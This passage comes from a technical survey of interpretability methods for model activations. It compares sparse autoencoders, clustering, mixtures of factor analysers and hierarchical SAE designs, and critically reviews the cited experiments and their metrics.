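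The sizes were 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, tested at six layers of each model. For every combination, the language model o4-mini read 200 sentences from each category and wrote a title and description. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded the set in three ways:

- Consistency is how accurately the grader can tell from the description which sentences belong to a category, measured by the F1 score.
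- Completeness is how well sentences fit the category they were assigned to, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Independence is the share of pairs of categories that the grader considers clearly different.

The researchers rescaled these grades within each model and averaged them. The combined score rose with the number of categories, but the gains slowed at 10 to 20 categories, or earlier for some models. The final sizes were between 5 and 15 categories.

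The dictionary for the smallest model has 10 latents. Its categories include:

| Category | What the sentences do |
| --- | --- |
| Algebraic manipulation steps | Substitute values, or simplify and rearrange an equation |
| Arithmetic computation | Carry out calculations and unit conversions |
| Symbolic derivation | Write down or transform mathematical expressions |
| Stating known equations | Recall a formula without applying it yet |
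| Symbol and term definitions | Explain what a symbol or term means |
| Background knowledge statements | Supply facts about the subject |
| Action step specification | Announce the next operation |
| Legal findings and conclusions | State the result of applying a legal rule |
| Answer declarations | Give the final answer |

A dictionary with only 10 latents can split one kind of reasoning step between two categories while leaving another kind in one broad category. Algebraic manipulation and symbolic derivation overlap, since the descriptions of both include substituting values and isolating variables. All legal conclusions share one category, which is defined partly by subject matter rather than type of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomies are biased towards mathematics.

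The score gives only limited support for the chosen sizes, because parts of it may rise with size whether or not the extra categories are useful. Suppose every category has one near-duplicate. With 10 categories, 5 of the 45 pairs are near-duplicates, so independence is 89 per cent. With 50 categories, 25 of the 1,225 pairs are near-duplicates, so independence is 98 per cent, although the list is just as repetitive. Narrower categories can also have more exact descriptions, which would raise the other two grades. Since the score has no penalty for a longer list, the choice of size depends on where the curve seems to flatten, and that can depend on the range plotted.

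Human checks support the category labels more than the number of categories. One person wrote titles and descriptions for the 15 categories of a 7-billion-parameter model without seeing the automatic versions. Eight matched the automatic versions fully, six matched partly and one did not match. Agreement between people and the automatic graders was moderate overall, at about 0.45 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but higher for clearly defined categories.

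Venhoff and colleagues also trained the 15-latent SAE for this model five times with different random seeds. They matched the latents of each pair of runs one to one, and on average 93 per cent of the matches had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with a figure of about 30 per cent that they cite for large SAEs. This comparison may overstate the difference, because they also report that decoder directions within their small SAEs were often nearly parallel, so a latent could pass the threshold even when matched with the wrong partner. Some matches did not pass, so the directions were not all interchangeable, but a fair test would also report how similar unmatched latents are. The experiment covers only one dictionary size, so it does not show whether the categories found with 15 latents would also appear with 10 or 20.

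The categories help to predict what the models do, to some extent. The researchers trained a steering vector for each category. Where the base model (the version without reasoning training) and the thinking model predicted different next tokens, they used the SAE to choose a category and added its vector to the base model's activations. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 per cent of the difference in accuracy on mathematics tests. In two of these models, choosing a category at random reduced the recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, so the distinctions between categories matter. These experiments used only the sizes already selected at the elbow. A better test of the size would repeat the steering with fewer and more categories and find where the recovery stops improving.

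## Clusters and sparse dictionaries on the same activations

Venhoff and colleagues turned a small SAE into a clustering by assigning each sentence to its strongest latent and ignoring the rest. SAEs normally use all their active latents, so a dictionary and a clustering with the same number of units can differ greatly in granularity. They can also differ in which concepts a single unit can pick out.

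### Counting attributes

Suppose texts differ in ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they are in French, contain a question or mention money, and that the network adds one direction to the activation for each attribute present. An SAE needs ten latents to represent every text. K-means puts each text in a single cluster, so it needs a cluster for every combination of attributes that occurs. If the attributes are independent, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations.

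With fewer clusters, k-means has to average over some attributes. Eight clusters can separate the eight combinations of three attributes, but each centroid then averages over the other seven attributes. If all the attributes are equally strong and each is present in half the texts, this clustering leaves 70 per cent of the variance unexplained.

The two counts are the same when attributes are mutually exclusive. If every text is in exactly one of ten languages, ten latents or ten clusters are enough. Rare attributes are an intermediate case. If each of ten attributes is independently present in 10 per cent of texts, 93 per cent of texts have at most two of them, which allows only 56 combinations. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and 1,000 attributes form almost half a million pairs.

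Counting bits instead of units removes the discrepancy in the first example. Naming one of 1,024 clusters takes 10 bits, and so does stating which of ten latents are on.

The argument depends on the network representing an input as the sum of its parts. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a vision network in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They summed its representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and the result resembled its representation of an image with both. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Across ten such examples, the sum was closer to the representation of the combined image than the representations of the separate images were to each other, which was not true of the raw pixels. The test is small and only covers objects side by side, so it gives only modest support for additivity in general.

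### Which shapes an encoder can isolate

A ReLU latent fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. Any latent that fires on the middle one also fires on at least one of the others. A k-means centroid at distance 2 has only the middle concept in its cluster.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out where a latent can fire for several types of SAE. They argue that an SAE finds a concept with a single latent only if the concept's shape fits the encoder. The table adds k-means for comparison:

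| Encoder | Where one unit is active | When one unit can isolate a concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates the concept from the others |
| TopK | In a set of pyramids | The concept has its own range of angles, and all concepts have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | The concept is far enough from the others |
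| K-means | Closer to its centroid than to any other | The concept is far enough from the others and does not occur together with them |

TopK requires all concepts to vary in the same number of dimensions because it activates the same number of latents on every input. A concept that varies in 30 dimensions needs more active latents than one that varies in six.

SpaDE, the researchers' own design, is partway between an SAE and a clustering. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points (prototypes). It multiplies these distances by a scaling factor and converts them into nonnegative strengths that add up to 1, with the largest strengths going to the nearest prototypes. If the three nearest prototypes are at squared distances 1, 1.5 and 4, their strengths are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at a scaling factor of 1. At a factor of 2 or more, the nearest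 prototype gets a strength of 1 and the others get 0, as in k-means.

The researchers first compared the encoders on clusters of points in a plane, at different distances from the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no line could separate. TopK did fairly poorly on both concepts, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

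Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, varying in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions. The other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster, though not equally well.

On real activations from the vision network DINOv2, each of the four SAEs had 200 latents. SpaDE's best latents matched the ten image classes most closely, and matched a few of them perfectly.

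As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, the concepts in all of these experiments excluded one another. This favours a distance-based encoder, because clustering then needs no more clusters than an SAE needs latents. With ten independent attributes, SpaDE might need prototypes for many combinations. An SAE can also still represent a concept when its F1 score is low. In the example with three distances, a single ReLU latent activates at a different strength for each concept, so a person can tell the concepts apart by that strength.

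### One family of methods on vision models

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, wrote k-means, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and SAEs as one problem. Let the rows of a matrix $A$ be activations. Each method looks for a dictionary $V$, with one concept per column, and a matrix of strengths $U$ that minimise

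$$\|A - UV^\top\|_F^2$$

which is the total squared error. They differ in what they allow:

- K-means allows a single 1 in each row of $U$ and zeros elsewhere.
- PCA requires the columns of $V$ to be perpendicular and of length 1.
- NMF allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$.
- An SAE computes $U$ from $A$ with a neural network and limits the number of nonzero strengths in each row.

NMF becomes equivalent to k-means if its concepts must also be perpendicular. When researchers apply PCA to one image class at a time, it may miss concepts that appear in every image. For example, if every photograph of a dog contains the dog's head, the head adds no variance, so PCA may not find it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that PCA is the only one of these classical methods that computes concept strengths linearly, and suggests that nonlinearity may be essential for finding good concepts.

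Fel and colleagues scored PCA, NMF and k-means on the last layer of three image classifiers, averaging over ten classes. SAEs were part of the framework but not of this comparison. The results for one classifier, ResNet50, were:

| Method | Relative error | Strengths equal to zero | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

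Instability measures how much the concepts change between subsets of the images, after one-to-one matching by cosine similarity. The methods rank in the same order in all three columns on the other two classifiers.

The methods differed greatly in their number of active units. K-means had 95 per cent zeros, which means it had about 20 concepts per class, with one active. If the other methods had the same number of concepts, NMF used about 11 at once and PCA used all 20. One would expect the same ranking by error from the number of active units alone, so the ranking is weak evidence of the quality of the concepts.

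The low instability of k-means is more informative, but as with the very small SAEs for reasoning steps, units may match well even if they represent different concepts. The activations are never negative, and all the centroids come from images of one class, so any two centroids may point in similar directions.

### Clusters with their own directions

A mixture of factor analysers reduces the need for extra clusters by giving each cluster a few directions of its own. It describes an activation in cluster $k$ as

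$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the cluster's directions, $z$ holds the activation's position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. This is a Gaussian mixture with a restricted covariance, which makes it practical for activations with thousands of numbers.

Local directions also reduce the number of clusters needed. The ten attributes that needed 1,024 k-means clusters fit into a single cluster with ten directions. However, the model determines only the space that these directions span. Rotating them within that space gives an equally good fit, so an individual direction need not correspond to an attribute.

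Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained such mixtures on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clusters, with ten directions per cluster, and was trained on 100 million activations. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separated contexts such as historic registers, sports leagues and committees. Others were broad, such as one for genres of fiction, with directions for fantasy, television and detective stories.

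When the number of clusters increased, more of them were narrow. This shift was strong in Gemma, but in Llama most clusters were still broad at a count of 32,000. The same cluster count can therefore give different levels of detail in different models. Broad concepts also spread over several clusters. A language model judged that 61 per cent of 670 clusters shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, although it counted merely related themes as shared.

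Shafran and colleagues measured squared error on Wikipedia text and compared the mixtures with k-means and with existing SAEs. The SAEs had about 65,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama:

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 1,000 | K-means, 32,000 | Mixture, 1,000 | Mixture, 32,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 6 | 0.592 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, 18 | 4.595 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
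| Llama, 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

In every layer, a mixture with 1,000 clusters did at least as well as k-means with 32,000, so adding a few local directions to each cluster helped about as much as using 32 times as many centroids. The k-means errors fell by only about 5 to 6 per cent each time the number of clusters doubled, leaving aside Llama's layer 8, where the rounded figures are too coarse to tell. If activations filled a continuous region evenly, that rate would correspond to roughly 20 to 30 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in each activation.

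The researchers state that SAEs had lower error in all settings, but their figures show two exceptions. The largest mixture had slightly lower error than the SAE in Gemma's layer 18, and every mixture had much lower error in Llama's layer 8. In that Llama layer, even k-means with 1,000 clusters, which used only one unit per activation, had less than a third of the SAE's error. A gap this large in only one layer could come from a poor fit between that SAE and the test data, so it is weak evidence for clustering.

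The mixtures and SAEs differed in both size and number of active units. A mixture with 32,000 clusters contains 352,000 vectors, counting centres and directions, but it mostly describes an activation with one cluster and ten coordinates. The Llama SAEs have 131,072 latents, of which about 50 are active. Naming the cluster takes 15 bits and naming the active latents takes about 636, not counting the coordinates or the latents' strengths. The mixture comes surprisingly close to the SAE in Llama's layer 22, given how much shorter its description is.

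### Interpretation, localisation and steering

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but the two methods were tested differently. A mixture had two parts to interpret, the centre and the combined local variation. Annotators accepted the local variation if the activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours in the cluster but not with the farthest points. For an SAE, a language model checked whether an existing description of each active latent fitted the context. A latent with a poor description could fail this test even if it represented something clear.

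Other tests asked whether the units locate variables that the model uses. In one benchmark, RAVEL, researchers replace part of a city's activation with the corresponding part from another city, and check whether the model changes the intended attribute, such as the continent, and leaves the others alone. Another, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores were:

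| Task | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, mixture | Llama, SAE | Llama, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The mixtures had an advantage here, because Shafran and colleagues trained new ones on the benchmark's training examples, while the SAEs had been trained on general text. The researchers tried 25 and 50 clusters for RAVEL, and 100 and 250 for multiple choice.

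A single factor analyser, which amounts to one cluster, did as well as the mixture on RAVEL, so having several clusters can't explain the mixture's lead over SAEs there. Having several clusters did help the mixture on multiple choice, where a single factor analyser scored only about 35. But PCA, which has no clusters, scored 77.9 on Gemma, close to the mixture, and 74.3 on Llama, above it.

To steer the model, the researchers either moved an activation part of the way towards a cluster's centre or added an SAE latent's direction to it. A language model then graded the resulting text for fluency and for the intended concept. The mixtures' median score was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Using more clusters did not consistently improve the score. Prompting the model to write about the concept worked better than either method.

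The form of the intervention explains much of this. In a check on 100 units from one Gemma layer, the mixture scored 0.24 when the researchers moved activations towards the centre and 0.124 when they added the centre. SAE latents scored 0.195 when added. A centre contains everything typical of a context, so it may help to produce text on a topic but is less suitable for changing a single property.

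*MAxBench* (2026) tests both methods on concept recovery, with pretrained SAEs and a mixture of 9,000 clusters. It selects the cluster with the highest value of

$$s_k = \text{mean of } r_k \text{ with the concept} - \text{mean of } r_k \text{ without it}$$

where $r_k$ is the probability that an activation belongs to cluster $k$. For the SAE, it selects the group of latents that best predicts the concept. This puts large mixtures at a disadvantage when a concept spans several clusters. If four clusters share a concept equally and contain nothing else, together they isolate it perfectly, but each has a score of only 0.25.

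### Several regions at once

A mixture describes each activation with one region. If an activation is the sum of points on several manifolds, the mixture may need a separate cluster for each combination of them, and the counting problem returns. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups an SAE's directions into blocks and lets a few blocks be active at once. Each block can represent a multidimensional region, and the active blocks are summed, as latents are in a standard SAE.

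They tested this on synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other known shapes. The blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, out of a possible 99. A TopK SAE explained about 53 per cent, because it scattered each shape over many latents. The mixture of factor analysers also failed to recover the shapes. These data follow the same model as the blocks, which gives the blocks an advantage.

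The comparison on a real vision network, DINOv3, is fairer in one respect because it measures description length, not just the number of units. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than SAEs, and the concepts they found usually had two to four dimensions. This is evidence that small groups of directions describe these activations better than single directions do, but it doesn't show that assigning each activation to one cluster would work better than an SAE.

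An ordinary SAE can also represent a region if a fixed group of latents spans it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that the best sparse code will use such a group for a region of $k$ dimensions if the reconstruction error is low and the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions is below $1/(2k-1)$. For ten dimensions, the limit is about 0.053. Even if the directions in a Llama dictionary of 32,768 latents were random, some pairs would reach about 0.09. At that similarity, the theorem covers regions of up to about five or six dimensions, though an SAE may still represent regions with more.

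Clustering can help after an SAE has split a region among several latents. Grouping latents by how strongly they tend to fire together or separately recovered the known manifolds in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic data. The number of groups is then a better guide to the number of concepts than the dictionary size is, because each manifold counts once however many latents cover it.

### Which method for which question

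Clustering suits questions about mutually exclusive kinds of input, such as which sense of a word a text uses. Each activation gets one label, so a researcher can count the cases and read a sample from each cluster. An SAE is better for properties that occur together. For example, a researcher can use one to find French-language questions about money without needing a unit for that exact combination. A mixture of factor analysers is useful for exploring how activations vary within a topic, but a person has to interpret its directions as a group.

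These comparisons do not show which method finds better concepts at equal description length. A direct test could fit k-means, a mixture model and an SAE to the same activations, allow each the same number of bits per activation, and score them on two sets of labels, one of mutually exclusive categories and one of attributes that vary independently. If the counting argument is right, k-means should come closer to the SAE's score on the exclusive categories than on the independent attributes.

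## Methods that learn several levels of detail at once

K-means and ordinary SAEs produce a feature set of one size, so a researcher who wants coarser or finer units has to rerun them with a different size. Agglomerative clustering produces clusterings of every size in one run. Several SAE designs are meant to achieve a similar result by keeping general and specific latents in one dictionary. The user still has to choose sizes for these designs, which differ in what makes one latent more general than another.

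### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents of one dictionary in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. The first $m_i$ latents form a prefix, which has to work as a dictionary by itself. Each training step has three parts:

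1. The encoder computes the strengths of all $m$ latents, and BatchTopK selects the active ones, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation $n$ times, first with only the active latents among the first $m_1$, then with those among the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary.
3. The loss adds up the errors of all $n$ reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} z_j\, d_j \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

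The last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. A latent in the first prefix contributes to all $n$ reconstructions, while a latent near the end of the order contributes only to the last reconstruction.

The extra terms penalize absorption. In the earlier example of the word "short", suppose the activation is the sum of a general direction ("starts with S") and a perpendicular specific one, both of length 1, and that the first prefix includes the general latent but not the specific one. If both latents fire, the first reconstruction misses only the specific direction, for a squared error of 1. If the specific latent absorbs the general direction, the full reconstruction is still perfect, but the first prefix has no active latent and its error is 2. Complete absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and removes at most $\lambda$ from the L1 penalty. It can lower the total loss only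 if $\lambda$ is above 1, and at that strength even a latent that reconstructs its feature perfectly adds more penalty than it removes in error.

A little absorption can still lower the total loss. If the general latent fires at $1-\delta$, the first error rises by $\delta^2$ and the penalty falls by $\lambda\delta$, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the general latent fires at 0.95, whereas in an ordinary SAE it would not fire at all.

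This protection depends on where the prefix boundaries are, because it applies only when a boundary separates the two latents. If both lie between the same two boundaries, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and the training loss discourages absorption no more than it does in an ordinary SAE.

Nesting also increases hedging, because each prefix lacks latents for many features. In their idealised case of several specific features with a shared direction, Zhang and colleagues calculate that nesting also makes the specific latents disappear at a lower sparsity penalty. With three such features, each with a separate part of length $\alpha = 0.5$, an ordinary SAE keeps the specific latents up to a penalty of 0.375. If the first prefix already supplies the general direction, a specific latent is worth activating only while the penalty is below $\alpha^2$, or 0.25. This assumes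 that the first latent represents the general direction, which Zhang and colleagues point out doesn't follow from the loss alone.

### Tests against ordinary SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues began with synthetic data in which 20 features form a tree and each can occur only together with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on this data, each with 20 latents. The general latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing whenever a more specific one fired, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also came close to the true feature directions.

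A small language model trained on children's stories gave a similar result. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer fired on "Lily", because that name now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and also a general latent that fired on all female names, including those two.

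The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The ordinary SAEs saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. With an average of 40 latents active, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

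Reconstruction worsened by little compared with the drop in absorption. Gemma's predictions worsened even less, and at higher L0 they were about as good with either kind of reconstruction. Training took about 50 per cent longer.

The researchers also tried to predict 35 yes-or-no labels, such as a text's language or a person's profession, from the single most useful latent. The Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and scored best of all the designs when few latents were active. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs' results on most tests improved or held steady, while those of other designs often got worse.

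However, first letters are a favourable test. They are very common concepts, so their latents are probably in an early prefix and the latents for single words in a later one. A rare general concept and its even rarer special cases might all be among the last 34,816 latents, where no boundary separates them, and the absorption score would not detect this.

On models trained only on board games, where the state of the board provides known features, the Matryoshka SAE did about as well as other SAEs up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 is high for a chess model whose activations have only 512 dimensions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting reduces the problems of ordinary SAEs without fully removing them.

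### Prefixes as dictionaries

If each prefix works as a dictionary, one training run replaces several. To test this, Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and compared every prefix with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same size and L0. The separate SAEs explained more variance. They also preserved the language model's predictions better, though this gap narrowed for larger prefixes. A researcher who needs only one small dictionary is therefore better off training it separately.

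The L0 of the five prefixes was 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32. The differences between these numbers show how often the latents in each group fire:

| Latents | Active per input | Average latent fires on one input in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2,304 | 22 | 105 |
| 2,305 to 4,608 | 3 | 770 |
| 4,609 to 9,216 | 2 | 2,300 |
| 9,217 to 18,432 | 2 | 4,600 |
| 18,433 to 36,864 | 3 | 6,100 |

The first 6 per cent of the latents account for more than two-thirds of the activity. Rarity increases most at the first boundary, so this dictionary has one group of common latents and four groups of rare ones rather than five evenly spaced levels.

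Bussmann and colleagues varied the prefix lengths and the weights of the loss terms, using a smaller training budget. Three nested dictionaries preserved Gemma's predictions better than five but had more absorption. Ten had slightly less absorption than five, but Gemma's predictions were much worse and the latents were harder to interpret. Weighting each loss term by the number of latents it adds also brought the predictions closer to those of an ordinary SAE, again with more absorption. These settings trade off absorption against worse predictions, with an ordinary SAE, which has only one prefix, at one end. Bussmann and colleagues chose five prefixes as a compromise.

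They also tried drawing the prefix lengths at random for each batch. Over enough batches, a boundary falls between any two latents, which should extend the protection to rare concepts. The results were similar to those with fixed lengths or slightly worse, but the tests again used fairly common concepts.

### A small SAE under each latent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but has no links between them, so nothing in it connects "Lily" to female names. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a growing line of work that builds such links into the SAE.

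Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The second kind of vector lies in a space of few dimensions. Their design has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top and attaches a small SAE to each of its latents:

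$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j\, x) \Big)$$

The matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers, and $U_j$ maps the result back to full size. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents and keeps only the strongest. It runs only when its parent is among the $k$ active latents. The loss includes a small extra term for the error of the top-level reconstruction alone, which encourages the parent latents to represent something themselves rather than only switch on their small SAEs.

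The dictionary has 16,384 parents with 16 sublatents each, for a total of 262,144 sublatents. The sublatents add little computation because only the small SAEs of the 32 active parents run on each input.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion Gemma 2 2B activations from Wikipedia text in many languages. The SAEs reconstructed activations much better than ordinary SAEs with 32 active latents, but part of the gain may come from having more active units, since 32 parents and their sublatents can total up to 64. First-letter absorption was also lower and grew more slowly with dictionary size.

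In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, against 3.1 in an ordinary SAE. French and Spanish shared 5.1, against 4.4. This suggests that the method learns fewer separate copies of the same concept for different languages, though the improvement is modest.

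The researchers checked the hierarchy by looking at examples. One parent responds to marriage and has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage. A parent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", and one for airports has sublatents for US airports, airport size and the token "airport". Only some of these sublatents are kinds of the parent concept, as a corgi is a kind of dog. Divorce is a topic related to marriage, and size is a property of airports. The sublatents never fire without their parent, but this isn't evidence of a hierarchy because the design forces it.

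Keeping only one sublatent active per parent suits mutually exclusive cases, such as breeds of dog. This works like a small clustering inside each parent, and like clustering, it handles independently varying properties poorly. If an airport is both large and American, only one of those two sublatents can be active. Every parent also gets the same number of sublatents, whether its concept has three special cases or 50.

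### Trees that change during training

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, let the number of children vary. Their SAE has two or four layers of latents. Each latent below the first layer has a parent in some earlier layer or is attached to an artificial root that is always on. If $p$ is the parent of latent $i$, the strengths are

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

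The loss of a Tree SAE sums the error of the first layer alone, the error of the first two layers together, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss with the layers as prefixes, so a Tree SAE amounts to a Matryoshka SAE with a gate on each child.

A child under a parent that rarely fires gets almost no training signal. Cao and colleagues therefore move dead children to parents with higher loss at intervals during training. For each parent, they add up the loss on all inputs where it is active and divide by the number of children it would have with one more. The parent with the highest result gets the next child. If two parents have losses of 12 and 5 and there are four children to share between them, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. In one experiment, this brought the dead share close to zero in every layer, while 8 per cent of the third layer stayed dead without it. Cao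 and colleagues still name dead latents as a weakness of the design.

Cao and colleagues also question how earlier work identified parent and child latents. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents using a version of the activation similarity that Bricken and colleagues used for splitting, calculated only on tokens where the possible child fires. Measures of this kind largely test whether the parent fires whenever the child does. One latent that Cao and colleagues examined fired on 20 per cent of tokens for no visible reason, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child because the time latent happened to fire weakly on those words.

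Their remedy is a second condition on the decoder directions. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires and take its weights as the true direction of the child's concept, $d^*$. The score of a pair is

$$\min\big(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\ d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

which is high only if both latents help to reconstruct that concept. The time latent had a low score with the political one and high scores with two latents for more specific expressions of time.

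Cao and colleagues then sampled 100 parents from each of several SAEs for GPT-2 small, all with 24,576 latents. A pair passed if both of its directions were among the five closest to the probe. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka, TopK or matching-pursuit SAEs, though some pairs in the Tree SAEs failed. The test somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because their gate and layered loss together push the parent towards the child's direction, as the researchers prove for a simple case. It still shows that the links in a trained tree are more than a by-product of firing patterns.

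The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well on absorption and splitting, and both beat TopK. The Tree SAE did better than Matryoshka with about 6,000 latents, but the advantage mostly disappeared with 49,000. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than either of the others. The explicit links seem useful mainly for finding related latents, since nesting alone gives most of the protection against absorption.

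### Choosing latents one after another

Matching pursuit is an older algorithm for sparse coding. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, use it in place of an SAE's encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all strengths at once from the activation, whereas matching pursuit repeats three steps on the remaining error $r$, which starts as the whole activation (minus the bias):

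1. Find the latent whose direction $d_j$ has the largest product $d_j \cdot r$.
2. Add this product to the latent's strength.
3. Subtract $(d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$ from $r$.

After each round, the remaining error is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, and it is never longer than before. This can correct the interference in the opening example of an SAE with three latents, whose directions were $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The activation $(1.4, -0.8)$ contained the features of latents 1 and 3 at strengths 2 and 1, and the ordinary encoder found only latent 1. Matching pursuit finds both:

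| Round | Latent chosen | Strength added | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | (0, −0.8) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.64 | (0.384, −0.288) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.384 | (0, −0.288) |

With more rounds, the strengths approach the correct values of 2 and 1. The method missed latent 3 at first because its product with the activation was negative, and detected it only after the first subtraction.

Costa and colleagues assume that directions on different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions on the same level may overlap. They call this conditional orthogonality. Their procedure relies on this assumption instead of assigning children to parents. If it chooses a general latent first, the next latent has to explain something perpendicular to the first, which should be a more specific concept. On synthetic data built to have this structure, their SAE recovered the similarities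 within and between levels, while ordinary SAEs and SAEs with a hierarchical training objective did not. The user can also change the number of rounds after training, and each additional round can only lower the error. Ordinary SAEs with a fixed number of active latents often get worse when this number changes.

The results on GPT-2 were less encouraging. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the four designs, but it showed even more absorption and splitting than TopK, and its latents were less interpretable.

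The greedy choice may explain this. Suppose the dictionary has a general latent along $f_1$ and an absorbing latent along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the input is $f_1 + f_2$. Their inner products with the input are 1 and about 1.41, so the algorithm selects the absorbing latent first. The remaining error is then zero, so it does not select the general latent. Because matching pursuit starts with the closest match, it selects the general concept first only if the dictionary already separates the levels.

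### Families of latents

A researcher can also leave training alone and look for levels in a finished dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues did this for their SAEs on abstracts of astrophysics and computer science papers. They kept only latents with reliable descriptions and built what they call feature families:

1. For each pair of latents, count the abstracts on which both fire and divide by the number on which one of them fires.
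2. Discard links with a value below 0.1.
3. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest links without forming loops.
4. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one, and read off a family below each latent that has no parent.
5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, then drop families that largely duplicate another.

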